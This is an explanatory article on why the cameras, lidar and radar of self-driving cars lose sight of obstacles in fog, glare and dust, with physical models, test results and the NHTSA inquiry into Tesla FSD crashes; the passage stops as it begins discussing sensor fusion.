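# Sensor failure of self-driving cars in fog and other bad weather as an example of accident risk

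## Background: how a self-driving car sees and what fog is

A self-driving car steers and brakes using what its sensors detect, and fog can take away much of that information even when every part of the car is working. Suppose a car travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) enters a fog bank where a van has stopped in the same lane with its lights off. In clear air, the sensors might have detected the van 300 metres away, ten seconds before the car reached it. In the fog, they might not detect it reliably enough to act on until it is 60 metres away, which leaves two seconds. Even if the car brakes hard at once, it needs about 60 metres to stop on a dry road. Whether it stops in time, hits the van slowly or hits it at full speed depends on what its software does in those two seconds and whether the car had already slowed down when the fog began.

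Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. A collision with the van would be an accident of this kind. Accident risk differs from misuse, which is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm.

### From the sensor to the brakes

For more than two decades, most developers built self-driving cars as a series of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical order. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation module compares the data with a map to locate the car. Perception software turns the raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. The sensors and perception software together make up the perception system. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds.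 A planning module then chooses a path and a speed, and a control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Information about the van has to pass through all of these stages. Perception must produce an entry for a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead in the car's own lane. From that entry, prediction can work out that the van will stay where it is, planning can choose to brake, and control can apply the brakes. If the entry is missing, the later stages still work as designed, but prediction has no van to forecast, planning treats the lane as free, and control holds the car at 108 km/h.

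Many newer systems merge the stages. In an end-to-end system, one neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) adopted this design in 2024 with version 12, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that end-to-end systems still have plenty of internal structure and differ from other systems in that their parts learn together, around the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo uses an intermediate design. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines the data from all the sensors but still produces explicit objects and road elements,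 which other software can check while the car is driving.

Fog is a problem for either design because it blocks some of the light before it reaches the car. A network trained on enough foggy footage may learn to slow down when the picture turns grey, but it cannot detect a van if no light from the van reaches the car. The designs differ in what an engineer can inspect after a crash. A modular system leaves a list of detected objects with the van missing, while a single network may leave little more than a steering command.

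### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from the scene. It is the sensor that can tell a red traffic light from a green one or read a road sign. It does not record distance, so the software has to estimate that from geometry, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in a car's outward-facing sensors.

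Lidar supplies its own light, so it works by night as well as by day. It sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return. A pulse that travels to the van at 60 metres and back covers 120 metres, which takes light 0.4 microseconds. (Some lidars measure a shift in the frequency of the returning light instead.) Repeating the measurement in many directions gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. But each pulse has to travel out and back through the same air that the light collected by a camera crosses only once.

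Radar works similarly, but with radio waves. Car radars typically operate at 77 to 79 gigahertz, a wavelength of just under 4 millimetres, and measure an object's distance, its direction and how fast it is approaching. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor lighting and highly resilient to bad weather, though it has other problems, such as false objects that appear when the signal bounces off several surfaces.

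Manufacturers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2026) uses all three in its sixth-generation vehicles and says that lidar and radar keep the car's perception going where a camera's view is limited. Waymo is describing its own product, however, and it mentions rain, snow and ice but not fog. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which has been examining the consequences. Cost is a large part of the disagreement. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo vehicle costs an order of magnitude more than that in a comparably capable Tesla, and they regard camera-only driving as a credible route to a mass market. But a camera-only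 car has no second kind of sensor to fall back on in fog.

### Who has to react

Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated limits, including limits on weather, with no human watching the road. FSD, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is driver assistance despite its name. It can handle an entire trip, but the driver must monitor it throughout and be ready to take over instantly. A Waymo robotaxi is an automated driving system, and its passengers don't have to monitor it or take over. In some automated systems, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system alerts them.

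The distinction is about duties rather than skill. Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, used the same camera-only approach as the company's consumer cars. At first, a Tesla employee rode in the passenger seat.

This division of duties determines who has to act when the car enters a fog bank, and with driver assistance it is the human. A person can recognise fog, but human eyes depend on the same light as the cameras, and someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months may not be looking very hard. NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in October 2024 and by March 2026 had identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. The count combines fog with glare and airborne dust, so it gives no rate for fog alone. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never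 detected it, much as in the example of the van. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene. The letter still refers to an alleged defect, and it requests more data rather than announcing a verdict.

With an automated driving system there is no driver to warn. The car has to notice the fog itself and do something about it.

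### What fog is

Fog is a cloud of very small water droplets at ground level that reduces horizontal visibility to below 1,000 metres. *Fog as seen from aircraft*, in the cloud atlas of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives that limit and puts the depth of a fog layer at anything from a few metres to several hundred. The limit comes more from aviation than from roads. In public forecasts, "fog" generally means visibility below 180 metres, according to *Fog*, a hazard description by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). A car on the motorway can see half a minute ahead when visibility is 900 metres, and the fog is a nuisance at most, but at 180 metres it can see only six seconds ahead. An engineer therefore learns little from the word "fog" in a weather record unless it comes with a visibility figure.

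Meteorologists measure visibility as the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. CIE's *meteorological optical range*, an entry in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination, explains that this threshold was chosen to roughly match what people ordinarily mean by visibility. Before there were instruments, observers judged visibility by eye, and the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* records that they had to be able to identify an object, not just see it against the background. A self-driving car faces much the same demand, because a grey patch that might be a van is of limited use to its planning software. The Met Office also explains that a modern visibility sensor examines a volume of air close to the instrument. A station can therefore report good visibility while a fog bank lies across a motorway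 a few kilometres away.

Fog contains very little water. In *Measurement report*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 27 fogs near Nanjing in eastern China, using an instrument that counts droplets between 1 and 50 micrometres in diameter (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The fogs averaged from 25 to 586 droplets per cubic centimetre of air, and none averaged more than 0.27 grams of liquid water per cubic metre, about five drops from a tap. Average droplet diameters, weighted towards larger droplets, ranged from roughly 4 to 16 micrometres.

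Those averages leave out much of the variation in fog. In 95% of the size distributions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the droplets clustered around two or three sizes, and the mix shifted as a fog formed and dissolved. Earlier field studies that they cite found clusters near 4 and 23 micrometres around Toronto, and near 11 and 22 outside Paris. Two fogs can therefore have considerably different mixes of droplet sizes, and how strongly a fog weakens light depends on that mix. The visibility figure also depends on the threshold used to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues had no visibility readings for six of their fogs, so they calculated them using a threshold of 2% of the original light, where the Met Office uses 5%. The 2% threshold gives a visibility about 30% longer for the same fog.

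Other bad weather affects a car in different ways. Raindrops are roughly ten to a thousand times larger than fog droplets, according to Atoptics, a website on atmospheric optics, and they fall, so rain also wets the lens and the road. Snow settles on the sensors and covers the lane markings. Wind or a passing lorry can suddenly raise a cloud of dust on a clear road. Glare is more light than a camera can handle. It involves no particles and doesn't affect radar.

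### What "sensor failure" means

People use the phrase "sensor failure" for situations that have little in common. In some cases, a part is broken. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, a fault, such as a dead pixel or a fading laser diode, produces an error, which is a wrong value. The error may then lead to a failure, in which the part stops doing its job. In other cases, the sensor works but dirt or ice covers its window. Because the dirt or ice is on the car, the car can sometimes remove it, and Waymo builds cleaning systems into its cameras for this purpose.

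Sensor failure in fog usually means that the sensor is working to its specification, but in conditions that the specification doesn't cover. A camera that produces a uniformly grey image in thick fog is accurately recording the grey air in front of it. Its window may be clean, and a mechanic who tested it the next morning would find nothing to repair.

Possenti and colleagues classify these problems slightly differently. They put dirt, ice and fog into one class of environmental faults, separate from broken hardware, and assign it to ISO 21448, the standard for hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed. This suits their purpose, since a muddy lens and a fog bank both spoil sensor data, and they are testing whether software can detect data they have corrupted artificially. It is less helpful for understanding what the car can do about the problem, which NHTSA's letter to Tesla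 addresses more directly. The letter defines reduced visibility by circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". A footnote mentions that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with a light shining into the camera, but it gives no such remedy for fog.

The categories can overlap. Moist air may condense on a cold lens as the car drives into fog, and a wiper or heater will then clear the lens but not the fog.

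## How fog degrades cameras and lidar

Fog weakens the light that reaches a sensor from an object and adds light from elsewhere. Both effects come from individual droplets, which absorb very little of the light that hits them and scatter the rest in new directions. How a droplet scatters light depends on its size relative to the wavelength, which Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, express as x = πD/λ, where D is the droplet's diameter and λ the wavelength. Most car lidars use infrared light of 905 nanometres (0.905 micrometres), for which a 10-micrometre droplet has an x of about 35. For car radar, x is below 0.01, and the waves pass through fog almost undisturbed.

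When x is well above 1, as it is for visible light and lidar, a droplet removes about twice as much light from a beam as falls on its cross-section. Adding up this loss over all the droplets in a cubic metre gives the extinction coefficient, β, the rate per metre at which fog removes light from a beam. Fog with 400 droplets per cubic centimetre, all 10 micrometres across, holds about 0.2 grams of water per cubic metre, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues measured near Nanjing. Its β is about 0.06 per metre, so a beam loses roughly 6% of its remaining strength with every metre. If the same water were divided into droplets half as wide, there would be eight times as many of them, with twice the total cross-section, so β would double.

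### Cameras: how contrast disappears

Engineers usually describe a foggy image with a model named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset, apply it to every pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. The distance to the object is d, and the transmission, t, is the share of the object's light that gets through d metres of fog. The atmospheric light, A, is the brightness of the fog itself, which the camera records when it points into fog so deep that nothing else is visible.

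The first term is the light from the object that still reaches the camera. The second is daylight that droplets between the object and the camera scatter into the lens. As distance increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so a distant object fades into the grey of the fog instead of going dark.

Subtracting A from both sides of the equation gives I − A = (J − A)t. The left side is the difference between the object and the fog behind it, and it is simply the clear-air difference multiplied by t. Contrast therefore falls exponentially with distance. Setting exp(−βd) to 0.05, the threshold that defines visibility, gives βd = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so:

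visibility = 3/β

Panwar and colleagues use a β of 0.06 per metre for dense fog, which corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres. They use 0.03 for moderate fog (100 metres) and 0.018 for light fog (about 165 metres).

Suppose a camera records brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, in proportion to the light. The fog has a brightness of 200, and a dark van would have a brightness of 40 in clear air. At 25 metres in the dense fog, 22% of the contrast remains and the van appears at 164, which is still easy to tell from 200. At 50 metres, 5% remains and the van appears at 192. Software can stretch the contrast of the image at this distance, although this magnifies the camera's noise by the same factor. At 100 metres the van would appear at 199.6, which the camera rounds to 200, so stretching can't separate it from the fog.

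The same arithmetic shows why the van in the opening example is harder to detect with its lights off. The difference in brightness between the dark van and the fog starts at 0.8 times the fog's brightness and falls to 5% of it at 46 metres. If a rear lamp appears ten times as bright as the fog, its difference starts at nine times the fog's brightness and does not fall to 5% until about 87 metres.

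The model assumes uniform fog and uniform daylight. On a road at night, headlights illuminate the nearest droplets most strongly, so A is no longer constant. Similarly, β changes at the sharp edge of a fog bank.

### Lidar: the loss on the way out and back

Fog scarcely alters the speed of light, so a lidar echo that returns still gives roughly the right distance. Its strength is the problem. For an object at distance R that is larger than the laser spot, the received power is:

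P = K·ρ·exp(−2βR)/R²

K combines the laser's power with the receiver's size and efficiency, and ρ is the object's reflectivity, the share of the light it sends back. The factor exp(−2βR) is the loss in the fog, with a 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice. The factor 1/R² applies even in clear air, because light scattered by a matt surface spreads out as it travels, so the receiver's lens catches a smaller share of it at longer range.

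The table below gives the camera and lidar losses in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The last two columns include the 1/R² loss and compare each echo with the echo from the same object at 10 metres in clear air.

| Distance | Remaining image contrast | Two-way lidar factor, exp(−2βR) | Lidar echo in clear air | Lidar echo in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
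| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 1% | 0.000006% |

At 50 metres the lidar factor is one-twentieth of the remaining image contrast, but this does not make the camera twenty times better. A camera receives light from the van and the fog together, so it has to pick out the van against the fog's brightness. A lidar receives the van's echo later than the light scattered by droplets in front of the van, so it can separate them by time. It can therefore use an extremely faint echo if little other light arrives at the same moment.

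A more powerful laser extends a lidar's range much less in fog than in clear air. Suppose a lidar can detect some object at up to 200 metres in clear air. According to the equation, its range for that object falls to about 31 metres when visibility is 50 metres. Ten times the laser power would extend the clear-air range to more than 600 metres, but the range in fog to only about 44 metres. Each additional metre of fog removes a fixed percentage of the remaining power, so even a large increase is lost within a few metres.

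### False echoes from the fog itself

Fog droplets also scatter some of the pulse's light straight back to the receiver. Most of this backscatter comes from fog close to the car, because light returning from there has crossed little fog and has not spread far. Immediately in front of the sensor, however, the laser beam and the receiver's field of view may not fully overlap, so the fog signal can rise over a short distance before it falls. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) includes this overlap as a separate factor in the lidar equation.

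If the backscatter exceeds the lidar's detection threshold, the lidar reports a point in mid-air. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes these points in dense fog as a doughnut around the sensor. If the planning software treated the doughnut as solid, the car could not move. In the simulations of *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), however, the false points appeared mostly where the lidar pointed towards open space. A nearby wall returns a stronger echo than the fog, but a distant object may not.

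Backscatter can also hide an object without creating a false point, so removing every false point would not restore the missing objects. Haider and colleagues explain that backscatter raises the background noise in the detector, where the echo of a dark object may disappear. It can also shift the peak of an echo slightly, causing an error in the measured distance.

The number of false points depends heavily on the make of lidar. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three lidars beside weather instruments on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, from October 2021 to March 2022. In fog, a Velodyne lidar produced almost no false points in the air. An Ouster began to produce them when visibility fell below 800 metres, and nearly all of them lay within half a metre of the sensor. A Blickfeld began to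 produce them at a visibility of 2,500 metres, which meteorologists would not call fog, and most of them lay between 3 and 10 metres away.

All three lidars work on the same principle and at similar wavelengths, so Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences largely to signal processing, which manufacturers do not disclose. A test of one lidar in fog is therefore weak evidence about another. A lidar that produces no false points may still have a short range in fog, because its manufacturer may have set a high threshold that also discards faint echoes from real objects.

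### First, strongest or last echo

A single lidar pulse can return several echoes. Part of it may reflect off the fog, part off the edge of a road sign and part off a van behind the sign. Many lidars report only one echo per pulse, and others report two or three.

In fog, the first echo a lidar receives is likely to come from the fog. The strongest echo also comes from the fog if the backscatter is stronger than the echo from a van ahead. Keeping the last echo is usually better, because objects lie behind the fog that obscures them. But if the van's echo is too weak to exceed the detection threshold, the last echo reported may also come from the fog.

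Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, compared the strongest-echo and last-echo settings by counting the points in each 25-centimetre slice of a test scene. In fog, the last echoes matched the clear-air scene better than the strongest echoes did. But the setting made almost no difference to how far away the lidar could detect a test panel, probably because the panel was wet and its echo was both the strongest and the last.

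Additional echoes were even less useful in natural fog. The Blickfeld lidar in Darmstadt could report three echoes per pulse, but Linnhoff and colleagues found that the second-strongest came from a test target in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

### Measurements in fog chambers and on test roads

Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars in a chamber at Clermont-Ferrand in France that can hold fog at a chosen visibility. The lidars, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, all used a wavelength of 905 nanometres and belong to an older generation. The scene contained a car, a traffic sign, a tyre and mannequins of two adults and a child. To measure range, a person carried panels half a metre square along the chamber on a pole, keeping them 1.5 metres from the body so that the lidar could separate panel and person.

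When visibility was below 40 metres, none of the four lidars could detect a panel 25 metres away, even one that reflected 90% of the light. Three had ranges within half a metre of one another, and the oldest model did worse. Panels may return more light to a lidar facing them when wet, so Bijelic and colleagues treat these ranges as upper limits.

The result agrees well with the lidar equation. The Velodyne models had a stated clear-air range of 120 metres for a target that reflects 80% of the light. At a visibility of 40 metres, the equation predicts a range of about 22 metres. The fog's extinction and the laser's limited power are therefore enough to explain most of the lost range in the chamber.

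The lidars' settings made their performance in fog somewhat worse. The Velodyne units automatically raised their laser power when a pulse returned no clear echo. In fog, they ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that the units treated strong backscatter from nearby droplets as a successful detection, and so did not raise the power when the distant target needed more. Manual adjustment increased the range, but too much power saturated the receiver in light fog, and too high a noise threshold removed real points. Using multiple echoes and adaptive thresholds together extended the range by only a few metres.

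In the thickest fog, with visibility of about 13 metres, all four lidars performed worse when the droplets were small than when they were large. In thinner fog, this difference disappeared or reversed. Visibility therefore predicts most, but not all, of a fog's effect on a lidar.

Linnhoff and colleagues object that tests in fog chambers often use fog so dense that automated vehicles would probably not be allowed to drive in it. A chamber also has walls, so a lidar never points into empty fog as it does on an open road. Natural fog is difficult to test in because it varies over metres and seconds. The Darmstadt visibility sensor averaged its readings over a minute and, for eye safety, pointed away from the lidars, so its readings could differ considerably from the visibility in front of them.

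Road tests of later lidars give ranges of the same order. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2023) tested a 905-nanometre lidar on a vehicle driven along a proving ground in South Korea that produces artificial fog from glycerine. The lidar measured roadside panels of 60 by 60 centimetres at distances from 10 to 50 metres, with five passes for each combination of weather and distance. It received fewer and weaker returned points in thick fog, with a visibility of 50 metres or less, than in rain of 30 to 40 millimetres an hour.

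The panel's material mattered a great deal. In the worst rain and fog, panels of white retroreflective film, the coating on road signs that sends light back towards its source, still returned at least 74% as many points as in clear weather. Aluminium and steel panels returned none at 20 to 30 metres. Bare, flat metal reflects much of the light away at an angle, so these panels are not a perfect substitute for a painted van. Even so, a lidar that still detects every road sign in fog may be missing other things beside the road. Bijelic and colleagues noticed a similar effect when the Ibeo lidars picked up the traffic sign and the car's number plate at lower visibilities than the Velodyne lidars did.

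A whole car is a larger target than a panel, and it has reflectors. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) describes tests at Seoul National University in which a car with two 905-nanometre lidars approached a stationary car in heavy fog. Detection software first found the stationary car at 27 to 47 metres, and satellite positioning on both cars confirmed these distances. On the day of one of these drives, the Korean weather service gave the visibility as 20 to 35 metres. A lidar can therefore detect a car at or somewhat beyond the visibility distance. However, all of these detection distances are shorter than the 60 metres a car needs to stop from 108 km/h.

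### Would a different wavelength help?

Most car lidars operate at 905 nanometres, where cheap silicon detectors work. The main alternative is 1,550 nanometres, which requires more expensive detectors. *Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* explains that the longer wavelength is safer for the eye, so safety rules allow a stronger laser.

Sources differ on whether lidar works better in fog at 905 or 1,550 nanometres. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes 1,550 nanometres as less sensitive to fog. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* reports that 905-nanometre lasers lost much less performance in humid, rainy and foggy conditions. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a laser study that also discusses lidar, cites some comparisons that found no significant difference in range and others in which the 905-nanometre device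 reached up to 60% further in fog.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. A frequently cited comparison by Wojtanowski and colleagues favours 905 nanometres, but according to *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* it was a numerical analysis, whereas Kutila and colleagues compared actual sensors. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) attributes the better performance of 1,550-nanometre devices in heavy fog to their higher emitted power. Comparing wavelengths at equal power shows the effect of the fog rather than differences between products.

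At equal power, dense fog probably weakens 905- and 1,550-nanometre light by similar amounts. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements by Ijaz and colleagues in which wavelengths between 600 and 1,500 nanometres suffered the same attenuation whenever visibility was below 500 metres. Fog holds so little water that absorption in the air can hardly matter, although water absorbs far more light at 1,550 nanometres than at 905 and several reviews count this against the longer wavelength. In the wettest of the Nanjing fogs, a beam travelling 50 metres out and 50 metres back would pass through the equivalent of a water film 0.027 millimetres thick. Water on the target or the sensor's window is a more plausible cause of trouble.

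The two lidar wavelengths differ more clearly in rain. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compared a 905-nanometre lidar with a 1,550-nanometre one on the same drive in heavy rain. The 905-nanometre lidar produced scattered false points from drops and spray. The 1,550-nanometre lidar returned markedly fewer and weaker points, along with clusters of false ones nearby. Neither performed well, and software that cleans up data from one might not suit the other.

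The extra power allowed at 1,550 nanometres extends a lidar's range in fog, but by the earlier calculation, even ten times the power adds only about 13 metres when visibility is 50 metres.

Much longer wavelengths may help more. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) compared lidars at 1,550 and 3,560 nanometres in a small fog chamber, each at one milliwatt. In mist that cut a separate test beam to about a hundred-thousandth of its strength, the 3,560-nanometre lidar still received a signal nearly 80 times stronger than the noise. The mist was artificial, and the benefit in natural fog would depend on droplet size. Light passes most easily around droplets smaller than its wavelength, but those in the Nanjing fogs had average diameters of 4 to 16 micrometres, larger than the lidar's 3.56-micrometre wavelength.

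### Recording the whole echo

An ordinary lidar looks for peaks in the returning light, converts the strongest one, two or three into points and discards the rest. In fog, the discarded light may include the faint echo from the van. A full-waveform lidar instead records how much light arrives at each moment after the pulse, so software can search the whole record for faint echoes from behind the fog.

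In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) built such a lidar with a detector that counts single photons. For each of roughly 200,000 directions, it stores 700 consecutive counts, each covering one nanosecond. Light travels 15 centimetres out and back in a nanosecond, so the 700 counts cover about 105 metres. Backscatter typically appears as a broad rise in the counts near the sensor, and the van as a narrow bump farther out.

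Ikeda and colleagues recorded 7,527 frames in an outdoor car park, with one to three cars standing 10 to 20 metres away. A fog machine blew fog between the lidar and the cars. Before adding the fog, they recorded each scene in clear air, so they knew where the echo from every surface should appear. They sorted the recordings by how much of the cars' echo strength remained in the fog. At least 70% remained in the easiest group and less than 40% in the hardest.

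An ordinary lidar would have lost many of the echoes from the car, especially in the hardest group. In the easiest group, the car's echo was among the three strongest peaks for 87.1% of the laser directions that should have hit the car. That share fell to 65.8% in the middle group and 34.9% in the hardest. A lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have captured the car in 11.6% of those directions in the hardest group.

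*Fog-FWL* describes a dataset for developing methods to recover hidden cars, but it has not yet recovered any. Ikeda and colleagues leave tests of such methods to a later version of the paper, and they plan to release the dataset after the paper's acceptance. The 34.9% figure is also less informative about the prospects for recovery than it may seem. When the researchers could find no peak near a car's expected position, they labelled that position as the car anyway. The remaining 65.1% therefore includes some directions in which a faint echo survives and others in which there may be nothing left to find. Recording the whole waveform helps only where an echo survives, since it can't bring back photons that never reached the detector. The cars also stood much closer than the distances at which a motorway driver needs warning, and a localised cloud from a machine is not the same as a kilometre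 of natural fog.

### Glare and airborne dust

Each camera pixel can register only up to a maximum brightness, and in glare anything brighter appears as the same white. When the sun is low over the road, this white patch may cover the vehicles ahead. A shorter exposure shrinks the patch but darkens the rest of the image. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, which spreads a bright veil across neighbouring parts of the image. This veil resembles the A(1 − t) term of the Koschmieder model, but it forms at the camera and so does not depend on the object's distance. Glare can therefore hide a pedestrian 10 metres away, while fog leaves nearby objects visible.

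Direct sun can disturb a lidar too. In Darmstadt, Linnhoff and colleagues recorded the rising sun crossing the lidars' field of view. The Blickfeld lidar and the Velodyne, which had produced almost no false points in fog, reported false points in the sun's direction at every distance in their range. In one recording, 90% of these points lay within three degrees of the sun's centre. More than half of the affected Blickfeld beams produced three false echoes each, so choosing the first, strongest or last echo would not have helped. Sunlight reflecting off a parked car had a similar effect. The Ouster lidar showed no false points from the sun.

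Airborne dust scatters light as fog does, but it absorbs more of it and tends to gather in dense clouds with clear air on either side. Suppose a passing lorry raises a dust cloud 5 metres thick in which β is 0.6 per metre. The cloud reduces contrast to 5%, as much as 50 metres of the dense fog does, and hides a van directly behind it as thoroughly as one farther away. A camera can lose its view within a second, without the gradual fading that often precedes thick fog.

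A lidar may report the near side of such a cloud as a surface. Bijelic and colleagues cite field recordings by Peynot and colleagues in which laser sensors detected the dust and missed the obstacles behind it. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes the same problem in mining, where developers used radar data to filter out the dust echoes. One of the Ibeo lidars in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber was a version for combine harvesters, with a lens and tinted cover adapted to nearby dust. It produced fewer false points in fog than the standard version, but its maximum range in clear air was 120 metres instead of 200.

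## Radar, and what combining sensors can and cannot do

Fog weakens radar signals far less than lidar signals, because radar waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide. Panwar and colleagues give droplet diameters of roughly 1 to 40 micrometres, while a 77-gigahertz radar wave is 3.9 millimetres long, about 100 times the diameter of the largest droplet.

### Why radio waves pass through fog

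A 10-micrometre droplet is about 20 wavelengths of visible light across, and it bends and reflects the light much as a glass bead would. A radar wave is so much longer that it is almost uniform across the droplet at any moment. It drives the electric charges in the water back and forth together, so the droplet acts as a tiny aerial that is far too short to radiate much power.

Fog droplets scatter radar waves by Rayleigh scattering, in which the scattered power grows with the sixth power of the droplet's diameter and falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. At 77 gigahertz, a 10-micrometre droplet scatters about a hundred-millionth of the power that falls on its cross-section and absorbs about 0.5%. Fog therefore returns no noticeable backscatter to a radar and does not produce the ring of false points that it produces around a lidar. Nearly all of the small loss is absorption, which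 depends on how much water the fog holds and hardly at all on droplet size.

ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the loss as:

γ = K·ρ

Here γ is the loss in decibels per kilometre, ρ is the liquid water in grams per cubic metre, and K depends on frequency and temperature. A loss of 3 decibels halves the power, and a loss of 10 leaves a tenth of it. At 77 gigahertz and 10 °C, K is about 3.1. The ITU puts the water content of fog at about 0.05 grams per cubic metre when visibility is 300 metres and 0.5 grams when it is 50 metres. The radar loss is therefore about 0.16 decibels per kilometre at 300 metres' visibility and 1.6 at 50 metres'.

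Light loses about 260 decibels per kilometre in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. On a round trip to a van 60 metres ahead, a radar wave loses about 4% of its power to the fog, and a lidar pulse loses more than 99.9%. ITU warns that fog can matter at around 100 gigahertz and above, but its recommendation is for satellite links, whose signals may cross kilometres of cloud.

Rain affects radar more than fog does. A raindrop 2 millimetres across is about half a wavelength wide, too large for Rayleigh scattering. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives 77-gigahertz radar a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain and 6 in heavy snow, and lidar a loss of about 35 in comparable rain. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), however, calculated in *Radars for Autonomous Driving* that rain weakens radar more than lidar. Either way, the loss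 from rain over 120 metres is much smaller than a lidar's loss in dense fog.

### What radar misses

Radar's long wavelength lets it pass through fog but also makes its image coarse. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna array. An array 10 centimetres wide can resolve about 2.2 degrees. To match the 0.1 degrees of a good lidar, the array would have to be about 2.2 metres across, wider than most cars.

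Older radars in road vehicles are called 3D radars because they measure distance, speed and horizontal angle. Newer 4D radars also measure the vertical angle. The table uses the resolutions that Srivastav and Mandal list for typical sensors, with the horizontal resolutions converted into widths at 60 metres.

| Sensor | Horizontal resolution | Width at 60 m | Vertical resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
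| 3D radar, near mode | 4° | 4.2 m | none |
| 3D radar, far mode | 1.5° | 1.6 m | none |
| 4D radar | 1° | 1.0 m | 1° |
| Solid-state lidar | 0.2° | 0.2 m | 0.2° |
| Spinning lidar | 0.1° | 0.1 m | 0.3° |

Two objects closer together than this width merge into one echo if they are at the same distance and moving at the same speed. If their speeds differ, radar can often separate them, because it measures speed to about 0.1 metres a second. From a car travelling at 30 metres a second, a lorry ahead moving at 20 appears to approach at 10, so it stands out from objects fixed to the road ahead, which appear to approach at 30.

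A stopped van does not stand out by its speed, because it approaches at 30 metres a second, just like the crash barrier, the road signs and the bridge ahead. A 3D radar does not measure height, so it may not distinguish a van under a bridge from the bridge. Many older driver-assistance systems ignored stationary radar echoes at high speed, because braking hard for every bridge would also cause accidents. A 4D radar reduces the problem by measuring height as well. A bridge 5 metres above the radar is nearly 5 degrees up at 60 metres, which is easy to resolve, but only 1.4 degrees up at 200 metres, which is harder.

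Radar also produces clutter, which means echoes that seem to come from places where there is no object. Walls and barriers that look rough in visible light act as mirrors for 4-millimetre waves. An echo that bounces off a barrier travels farther and arrives from a different direction, so the radar shows a vehicle where there is none. Such reflections can also be useful, because a wave that bounces off the road beneath a lorry may reveal the car in front of it, which neither camera nor lidar can detect.

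To limit clutter, radar software usually keeps an echo only if it is stronger than the average of its surroundings by some margin. A pedestrian returns far less power than a bus, and Srivastav and Mandal warn that this filter can discard weak echoes from real road users. Radar also cannot read traffic lights, and in fog it is much better at detecting an object ahead than at identifying it.

### Early, feature-level and late fusion

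Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, so that one sensor's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. Suppose the van is 60 metres ahead in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The camera image has about 3% of its contrast left, the lidar receives no echo from the van, and the radar receives a clear one. Whether the car brakes depends on the stage at which its software combines the three kinds of data.

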